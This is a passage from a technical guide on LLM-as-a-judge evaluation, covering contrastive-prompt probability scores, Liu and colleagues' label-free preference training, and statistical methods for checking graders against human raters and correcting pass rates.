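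### What the subtraction removes

Without the subtraction, the worse reply, "That is good", would score higher. Its probability after the good-response prompt is 0.001, compared with 0.0006 for "That is not kind", mainly because it is one word shorter. Length, grammar, topic and common words affect a text's probability in much the same way after either prompt, so the subtraction cancels most of their influence.

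Graders that write scores are exposed to this influence too. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara found in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) that graders of summaries preferred text that a language model can easily predict. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B rated likely sentences higher than people did.

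Training results give some evidence that the shared part cancels. In *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models using the token-by-token differences, with a correct solution as one context and an incorrect solution as the other. Training a model only to move towards its behaviour after a correct solution made its answers shorter. When a model was trained only to move away from its behaviour after an incorrect solution, its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and accuracy collapsed. Using both kept the length under control and raised accuracy.

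### What is left in the score

The subtraction removes only the effects that the two contexts share. If the model associates "excellent" with headings and a polite opening, these features will raise the score regardless of the answer's content. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) addresses a similar problem in training by penalizing words that would be just as likely in reply to unrelated inputs.

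The score also depends on the question. In *EXACT*, a 2026 paper on personalizing a model's replies, the reward implied by a change of prompt includes a term that is the same for every answer to a question but differs between questions. This term cancels when the evaluator compares two answers to the same question, but not when the questions differ. The evaluator therefore can't conclude that an essay scoring +5 on one topic is better than an essay scoring +3 on another.

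Length affects this score too, because the score is a sum over tokens. If every token adds 0.05, a 100-token answer scores 5 and a 400-token answer of the same quality scores 20. Dividing by the number of tokens fixes this but makes a short fault count for less in a longer answer. A dangerous ten-token sentence in which every token contributes −1 lowers the average by 0.1 in a 100-token answer but by only 0.01 in a 1,000-token one.

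Baumann and colleagues found that averaging the differences over a whole response gave a number close to zero, and that 50 steps of training on it brought no improvement. But they trained only on incorrect responses, so the result doesn't show whether the average can separate correct responses from incorrect ones.

### "Good photo" and "bad photo"

Image researchers used opposite prompts in a similar way two years before Liu and colleagues. Wang, Chan and Loy (2022), in *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images*, worked with CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption matches an image. They computed the match s₁ with "Good photo." and the match s₂ with "Bad photo.", then combined them:

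score = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂).

The result depends only on s₁ − s₂, so this method also subtracts one score from the other, although CLIP compares an image with a caption rather than giving the image's probability. Scores from a single caption had correlated poorly with human ratings, partly because many descriptions are ambiguous. For instance, "a rich image" can mean an image that is full of detail or about wealth.

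The wording of the pair made a very large difference. These are rank correlations with human ratings on KonIQ-10k, a standard collection of photos:

| Pair of captions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| "Good photo." / "Bad photo." | 0.695 |
| "High definition photo." / "Low definition photo." | 0.592 |
| "High quality photo." / "Low quality photo." | 0.537 |
| "There is good in the photo." / "There is bad in the photo." | 0.214 |
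| "A photo of good." / "A photo of bad." | 0.116 |

The last two pairs are odd English, which may explain part of the drop, but "high quality" is a natural phrase and still did much worse than "good". When the team used human ratings to adjust the captions' internal representation, the correlation rose to 0.895.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable table for text. Liu and colleagues say, without giving figures, that a longer pair of prompts had similar effects to their main pair. The longer pair was badly matched, since one prompt listed ten safety principles and the other only asked for helpful, detailed answers. Using several bad-response contexts makes the score depend less on any one of them. *RLCSD* (2026), another training method, averages the model's probabilities over several incorrect solutions. It also never puts the response being scored into a context, because a model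 that has just read a text becomes overconfident about every word of it.

### Training data without human labels

Liu and colleagues wanted pairs of better and worse responses to train a model to be harmless and helpful, without paying people to label them. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each question, the model wrote one response after each of two opposite prompts. For harmlessness, the prompts were short labels placed just before the response, "law-abiding, ethical, inoffensive response" and "illegal, unethical, toxic response". For helpfulness, the labels were "giving a helpful response" and "giving an unhelpful response".

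The good-response prompt didn't always produce the better response. Asked for the easiest way to make someone cry, the model suggested telling them "you never loved them" after the good-response prompt, and cutting onions after the other. The team therefore had the same model score each pair of responses a₁ and a₂:

R(q, a₁, a₂) = log [P(a₁ | c+, q) / P(a₁ | c−, q)] − log [P(a₂ | c+, q) / P(a₂ | c−, q)].

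A positive R favours a₁, the response written after the good-response prompt. For the two replies about the teacher, R would be 2.08 − (−2.08) = 4.16. For the question about crying, R was −6.0, which correctly favoured the reply about onions.

The team then trained the model with a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes one response more likely relative to another. The training aimed for a larger difference when R was larger, up to a limit of 40. GPT-4 compared the trained 7B model's responses with those of other models on questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and judged some of the comparisons to be ties.

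| Compared with | Source of its training signal | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before this training | None | 55% | 8% |
| RLAIF | The model states which response is better | 56% | 8% |
| Context distillation | The model imitates its own well-prompted responses | 42% | 15% |
| RLCD | The good-response prompt's answer always counts as better | 43% | 25% |
| DPO | Human preferences | 45% | 34% |
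| Reinforcement learning | Human preferences | 40% | 38% |

With about 2,000 test questions, the two-point lead in the last row could be due to chance. A separate reward model that measures harm (lower is better) scored the trained model at 1.92, RLCD at 3.32 and the original at 6.28.

These results test the whole training method more than the score. Writing the responses under opposite prompts apparently mattered more than scoring them. The full method beat a version without R by only 30% to 17%, but it beat a version that kept R and wrote both responses with the same prompt by 53% to 24%.

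### Whose text the model is scoring

A more direct test is how often each method picks the response people preferred. Liu and colleagues used pairs from the safety dataset, which already had human preferences, and 1,000 newly labelled pairs that the model had written under the two prompts.

| Method | Pairs from the dataset | Pairs the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, stated choice | 52.2% | 56.8% |
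| Llama 2 7B, probabilities | 51.0% | 79.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, stated choice | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| Llama 2 13B, probabilities | 53.6% | 80.4% |
| Llama 2 70B, stated choice | 62.3% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4, stated choice | 85.2% | 87.4% |

When a 7B model judged text it had written, its probabilities were more accurate than the stated choices of a model ten times its size. But these pairs favour the method, because a response written after the good-response prompt will usually be more likely after that prompt. The score may therefore partly reflect which prompt produced which response. The comparison leaves out the obvious baseline of always picking the response written after the good-response prompt. The score does carry some further information, because GPT-4 still tended to prefer the higher-scoring response when both came from the same prompt.

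On the dataset's own pairs, comparing the probabilities worked little better than chance. Those pairs were not much harder, since GPT-4 did almost as well on them. Liu and colleagues suggest that responses from other sources differ in many ways besides harmlessness, all of which can affect the probabilities. This is a serious problem for grading, where the outputs usually come from other models or from people.

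Recent work has had more success with a model's own text. Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, use the same subtraction to steer a model while it answers. The model writes several partial answers and continues from those with the best scores. The score combines the text's ordinary log-probability with the average difference per token between two contexts, one introducing an example with "excellent reasoning" and the other an example with "wrong reasoning".

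On a set of mathematics problems, a small Qwen model got 39.8% right with no added contexts and 50.9% with the opposite ones. It got 38.0% with two neutral contexts, which assigned the response to "control group one" or "control group two", so the gain came from the contexts' opposite meanings, not the extra text. The team tested only small open-weight models.

Comparing probabilities under different prompts can help score other models' text if the differences are weighted to fit people's choices. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared a response's probability after a plain prompt with its probability after prompts for about 40 qualities, such as "You are an emotional AI assistant". It then weighted these differences to fit one person's past choices. With 50 examples from one real user, the method predicted 70% of that user's new choices between responses that the scoring model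 had not written. The test included only six real users, and the method learned each person's taste, not general quality.

A score that compares an output's probability under two prompts may also depend too much on the output's exact wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied related scores, which compare a text's probability under a trained model and under the original version of that model. These scores relied more on particular words than scores from a separate output layer did, and they tended to be less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses. Prompting doesn't involve that training, so the weakness may not carry over, but rescoring a few paraphrased outputs would show whether it does.

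Another possible replacement uses no opposite prompts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that a reward can be calculated from an ordinary model's raw outputs, assuming the model learned from nearly optimal examples.

### Compared with asking for a score

The method needs the probability of a text that the evaluator supplies, which many commercial models don't provide. Some return probabilities only for tokens they generate, which is enough for averaging over possible scores but not for this method. A developer could use an open-weight model to score a commercial model's outputs, but it would then be scoring text that another model wrote, a case in which Liu and colleagues' method failed.

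Where the probabilities are available, the method takes little compute, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once, whereas it has to write comments one token at a time. The calculation involves no random sampling, so there is little reason to repeat it. Tan and colleagues' search rescored partial answers repeatedly and still used only about 1.5 times as much compute as an ordinary search.

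The score comes without reasons, so an evaluator can highlight the tokens that contributed most, such as "not" in the reply about the teacher, but has to work out why they mattered. Using a separate pair of prompts for each criterion helps a little. *Interpretable Image Quality Assessment via CLIP with Multiple Antonym-Prompt Pairs* (2023) does this for photos, with one pair each for sharpness, noise and brightness. A grader's written comments are easier to check, even if they don't always match its score.

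Since the model never chooses a number from a rubric, it can't give everything a 4, but leniency becomes a problem again when a developer has to set a pass mark. The meaning of a zero score depends on how strongly the two prompts are worded, so zero may not be the right pass mark. In Liu and colleagues' data, GPT-4 preferred the response that R ranked higher only 35% of the time when R was between 0 and 10, compared with 80% when R was above 30. A developer would need human-scored outputs to set the pass mark, just as with a lenient grader's scores.

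## Checking the pair against human raters

Subtracting a constant, fitting weights and setting a pass mark all require human scores. A developer who collects these scores carefully and sets some aside for testing can also use them to check whether a pair is worth the second call.

### Collecting the scores

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) suggests testing an application built on a language model with at least 100 examples, deliberately including edge cases. A random sample may contain too few weak outputs. For example, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that people gave a 5 for factual consistency 89% of the time in SummEval, the collection of news summaries that *Beyond Consensus* also used.

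A developer can add weak outputs from worse models or from known failures, but shouldn't choose them by the grader's low scores, because the grader already catches those outputs and its catch rate would look too high. A wider range of quality also tends to raise correlations, so two prompts are comparable only on the same sample. To estimate the grader's average bias in normal use, the developer has to weight the added outputs down to their usual share.

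At least three people should score each output, independently and without seeing the grader's scores. Calderon and colleagues point out that with only two raters, the grader can be compared with each individual but not with a consensus.

The raters and the grader should also use the same rubric and scale. The Korean essay raters marked content out of 25, and organization and expression out of 10 each. *Beyond Consensus* divided each mark by its maximum and multiplied by 5, so a mark of zero stayed at 0 even though the graders' scale began at 1. If zero was the lowest possible mark, converting it to 1 would have raised the human average from 3.49 to about 3.79. That 0.3-point difference is larger than the generous prompt's effect on the essay scores. The rankings would stay the same, but the neutral grader would look much harsher.

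The next step is to measure how well the human raters agree with each other, because this limits how well any grader can agree with them. If any two raters' scores correlate at 0.5 and their errors are independent, one rater's scores will correlate at about 0.58 with the average of two others. Even a grader that knew every essay's true quality would reach only 0.87 with the average of three. A grader at 0.6 would therefore be doing about as well as a person, though its score may look mediocre.

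### Dividing the data and computing intervals

The developer uses one part of the data to choose prompts, constants and weights, and saves the other part for the final test. Otherwise the winning prompt will look better than it is, like the best of Corsi and colleagues' 81 combinations. Related outputs should go in the same part. For example, the 700 summaries in *Beyond Consensus* cover 100 articles, so all seven summaries of an article should stay together.

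A bootstrap gives an interval for any measure. The developer draws a new sample of the same size from the test outputs, allowing repeats, and recomputes the measure. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

The bootstrap should resample outputs, not calls. Suppose a grader scores 100 essays ten times each and the margin of error on its average bias is ±0.16 points. Treating the 1,000 calls as 1,000 essays would shrink the margin to about ±0.05, although scoring the same essays again provides no information about how the grader would score other essays.

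If outputs come in groups, the groups are the right unit to resample when computing confidence intervals. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of review items as similar or not, then computed its intervals by resampling the 82 papers the pairs came from.

To compare two prompts, the developer resamples the same outputs for both and computes the difference each time. *Beyond Consensus* did this 10,000 times but kept the same six models throughout, so its significance tests don't show whether the results would hold for other models. Detecting small differences in ranking requires large samples. With 100 outputs, a correlation of 0.5 has a margin of error of about ±0.15. The margin for the difference between two prompts is usually smaller because both grade the same outputs.

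### What each measure responds to

| Measure | Definition | Changes with level? | Changes with ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Average of grader's score minus human score | Yes | No |
| Root-mean-square error | Square root of the average squared difference | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted kappa | 1 − (average squared difference ÷ the value expected by chance) | Yes | Yes |
| Spearman correlation | Correlation between the two sets of ranks | No | Yes |
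| Kendall correlation | (Pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ number of pairs, adjusted for ties | No | Yes |
| Acceptance and catch rates | Share of good outputs accepted; share of bad outputs rejected | Yes | Yes |

Kappa can use other weights, but squared differences are common for scores. The value expected by chance comes from pairing every human score with every grader score, including scores for different outputs.

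The six invented essays show how these measures can give different results. People gave them scores of 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and the generous prompt gave them 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The average squared difference is 1.33, and the value expected by chance is 3.33, so kappa is 1 − 1.33/3.33 = 0.60.

Suppose the developer now makes the generous prompt less generous, and every score drops by exactly one point. In the table, "good" means a human score of at least 3, and the grader accepts an essay if it gives the essay at least 3.

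| Scores | Mean difference | Error | Kappa | Spearman | Kendall | Good accepted | Bad caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | +1.00 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Severe | −1.17 | 1.35 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Softened generous | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Average of generous and severe | −0.08 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

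Softening the prompt raises kappa from 0.60 to 0.86, and the grader now identifies both bad essays, but it ranks the essays exactly as before. Subtracting 1 from the old scores would have had the same effect, so the higher kappa alone doesn't show that the new prompt made the grader better at judging essays.

Averaging the generous and severe scores puts the two best essays in the right order, which the generous scores alone don't. But the average also gives different scores to two essays that people scored the same, so its Kendall correlation barely rises.

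### Tests for a pair

A generous score should be at least as high as the severe score for the same output. All six essays pass this check, with gaps of 1 to 3 points. On real data, noise will cause some failures. If the true gap is one point and repeated calls have a standard deviation of 0.6, the severe score will be higher for about 12% of outputs with one call per prompt. Repeating the calls for those outputs shows which reversals persist, and the written comments on them may reveal an instruction that the grader misread. The developer should keep the sign of each gap, because an absolute gap hides reversals.

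The next check is whether each prompt adds information beyond the other. On the six essays, a line fitted to the generous scores alone has an error of 0.41, while the earlier fit to both scores has an error of 0.33. But on essays left out of the fitting, the error is 0.70 with or without the severe scores. With real data, the developer should make this comparison on the test part and repeat it with the prompts swapped.

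A fair trial also gives every method the same number of calls and the same corrections:

| Method | Calls per output | Correction fitted on the first part of the data |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral prompt | 1 | Constant |
| Two neutral prompts, worded differently | 2 | Constant |
| Two for-and-against prompts, worded differently | 2 | Constant |
| Generous and severe, averaged | 2 | Constant |
| Two neutral prompts, weighted | 2 | Constant and two weights |
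| Generous and severe, weighted | 2 | Constant and two weights |

If the pair beats the raw neutral score but not the corrected one, it only improved the overall level of the scores. If it beats one corrected neutral call but not the average of two, the benefit came from averaging.

In *Beyond Consensus*, two neutral graders did better than a generous and severe pair at equal cost when the graders discussed with each other. The study doesn't compare two separate neutral calls with separate calls to the generous and severe graders.

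Finally, the developer should repeat the study with another model and another group of raters, and rerun the tests after every change to the prompt, because a seemingly harmless edit can make a model perform much worse. When Commey added general-purpose rules to a prompt for answering from retrieved documents, Qwen 2.5 7B passed only 9 of 30 test cases, down from 26.

### Can the grader stand in for a person?

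None of these measures has a natural cut-off for "good enough". The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues instead checks whether the grader agrees with a group of raters about as well as a member of that group does.

The test removes one rater at a time. For each output, it compares the grader's distance from the remaining raters with the removed rater's distance from them. Suppose three people give an essay 3, 4 and 4, and the grader gives it a 4. With the first rater removed, the grader matches the other two while the removed rater is a point away, so the grader wins. With the second removed, the grader and that rater both gave a 4, so they tie.

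Let F be the share of outputs on which the grader does at least as well as the removed rater, and H the share on which the rater does at least as well as the grader. The grader beats that rater if F is significantly larger than H − ε, where ε is an allowance for the grader being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, and a smaller value if the raters agree poorly. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the raters, after a correction for multiple tests.

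A grader can pass the test and still do worse than a person. Suppose the grader wins on 20% of outputs, the expert wins on 30% and they tie on the rest. The grader wins or ties on 70% (F = 0.7) and the expert on 80% (H = 0.8), so with an ε of 0.2, F has to exceed 0.6. With these shares, the evidence is too weak on 100 outputs (p ≈ 0.08), but on 200 the grader passes against this expert (p ≈ 0.02), before the correction for several tests. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 outputs were usually enough with an ε of 0.2.

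A grader can do well on the test just because its scores are about as high as people's. On SummEval, GPT-4o's scores correlated with people's at 0.54, and Mistral 7B's at only 0.12. But Mistral did at least as well as a removed rater 62% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On consistency, Mistral gave mostly 5s, as people did, while the other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Mistral passed on consistency and failed on the other three criteria. A grader with a generous prompt could pass for the same reason.

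Calderon and colleagues describe a version of the test that replaces all scores with ranks. Running both versions would show whether a pair passes because it orders outputs well or because its scores are close to those people usually give. A change that brings scores closer to people's can also improve the ranking. Adding four scored examples to GPT-4o-mini's prompt raised the average share of SummEval raters it beat from 0% to 77% and its correlation with people from 0.49 to 0.60.

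The original test needs the same people to score every output, which is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their test repeatedly draws a sample of outputs and picks three human scores for each, then replaces one of the three with the grader's score. It compares the agreement within the two panels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. The grader passes if, in at least 95% of the draws,

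mixed agreement > human agreement − 0.1 × (1 − human agreement).

If human agreement is 0.60, the margin is 0.04 and the mixed panel's agreement has to stay above 0.56. In simulations where the better scorer was known, graders that were better than the human raters passed 88% of the time with 100 outputs and 98% with 200. Worse graders passed less than 5% of the time.

On real data, the team ran the test on 18 models, using 20 collections of texts, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 cases with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 when the team counted a pass under any of up to five prompting methods. Some of the extra passes may be luck, since each additional prompt is another chance to pass. A developer who has tried several pairs should therefore run the test once, on the outputs set aside for testing.

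One image collection had known correct labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Without known labels, the test can't detect mistakes that the grader and the raters share.

### Correcting a pass rate

Sometimes a developer doesn't need to know which outputs are good, only what share of them are. Jain and colleagues' formula gives the share that a grader accepts when its acceptance and catch rates are known. Solving it for the true share gives

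true share = (share accepted + catch rate − 1) / (acceptance rate + catch rate − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for graders. The denominator, often called J, is the quantity p from the earlier model of leniency. If it is zero, the grader accepts good and bad outputs equally often and no correction is possible.

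*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a grader that accepts 90% of good outputs and rejects 70% of bad ones. Suppose it accepts 600 of 1,000 outputs. The corrected share of good outputs is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6 = 50%.

The two rates are themselves estimates, and the interval has to reflect that. If s is the share accepted, t the corrected share, a the acceptance rate and c the catch rate, then

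variance = [s(1 − s)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / J²,

where n is the number of outputs graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs that people labelled. With 100 of each, the margin is about ±10 percentage points. The uncorrected 60% would have a margin of only ±3 points, which excludes the right answer. Grading an unlimited number of outputs would still leave a margin of ±9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for limited samples and recommend a pilot with about ten labels of each kind to decide how to divide the rest.

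In this example, the developer would do better without the grader. If people labelled 200 of the outputs, chosen at random, and the developer reported the share they accepted, the margin of error would be ±7 points. The formula of Lee and colleagues implies that, when the acceptance and catch rates are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the grader to beat human labels alone, even in the most favorable case, where half the outputs are good. Lee and colleagues tried seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

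The corrected grader becomes more attractive if its rates can serve for many later batches. The correction allows the share of good outputs to change from batch to batch, but it assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can fail. Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions. Its J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate:

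| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using one shared set of error rates made the estimate worse than leaving it uncorrected, and the interval was too narrow to reflect the error. Using separate rates fixed the overconfidence but made the interval too wide to be useful.

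Prediction-powered inference, the only method in the table to get the direction right, starts from the human labels:

estimate = human average on labelled outputs + λ × (grader's average on all outputs − grader's average on labelled outputs).

The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the grader is poor, so the estimate approaches the human average. With λ = 1 and numerical scores, the method subtracts the grader's average bias. It needs labelled outputs that resemble the ones being graded, so a new model usually requires new labels.

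A pair also provides a check on these corrections, because the generous and severe prompts' corrected pass rates estimate the same true share and should match, even though the prompts have different acceptance and catch rates. If the corrected pass rate is 50% for the generous prompt and 35% for the severe one, and the margins of error are too small to explain the difference, at least one prompt's error rates no longer apply.

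A grader that flags almost nothing needs careful checking, because it may be missing many bad outputs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If a grader catches 20% of bad outputs and flags none of 100, the true share of bad outputs could still be as high as about 15%.

### When raters disagree or are lenient

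Low agreement can mean that the rubric is vague, that the raters need training or that people really hold different views. The developer should read some of the disputed outputs before deciding which is the cause. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, even a grader that answered at random sometimes passed their test when human agreement was below 0.1. They advise against running the test when agreement is below 0.2.

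If raters disagree because they hold different views, an average can hide which raters the grader agrees with. Omar and colleagues tested four models on DICES-350, a collection of conversations that people had rated for safety. All four passed when the raters were pooled. When the models had to pass separately in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. A pair of prompts needs the same check, because a level of severity that matches one group's ratings may not match another's.

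Individual raters also differ in strictness. If each rater scored a different random set of outputs, the developer can estimate each rater's strictness from their average score and correct for it. Without this correction, an output that happened to get a harsh rater will look worse than it is, which distorts the ranking as well as the scores.

If all the raters are lenient, agreement among them won't reveal it. The developer can check for leniency by planting faults in some otherwise good outputs, for example by changing a date or deleting a key piece of evidence. If the raters still give those outputs a 5, their scores are a poor standard for a severe prompt, which would look too harsh when it correctly marked the faults down. The developer can also have an expert rescore a random set of outputs without seeing any earlier scores. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of their test for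 this situation, which compares how close the grader and the ordinary raters come to a single expert.

Even with good raters, a grader can match their average strictness and still judge badly. A grader that gave all six invented essays a 3 would match the human average exactly. Its error would be 1.29, lower than the severe prompt's 1.35, although it would not distinguish any essay from another. Its kappa would be zero, which would reveal the problem, but kappa also rose for the softened prompt when only the level of its scores had changed.

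Level still matters wherever scores have consequences, because a grader that is a point too harsh can fail a student who should pass, even if it ranks students accurately. But a pair is justified only if it still does better than the other methods after the level of each has been corrected, with a better ranking, a higher J or a smaller error on the outputs set aside for testing.
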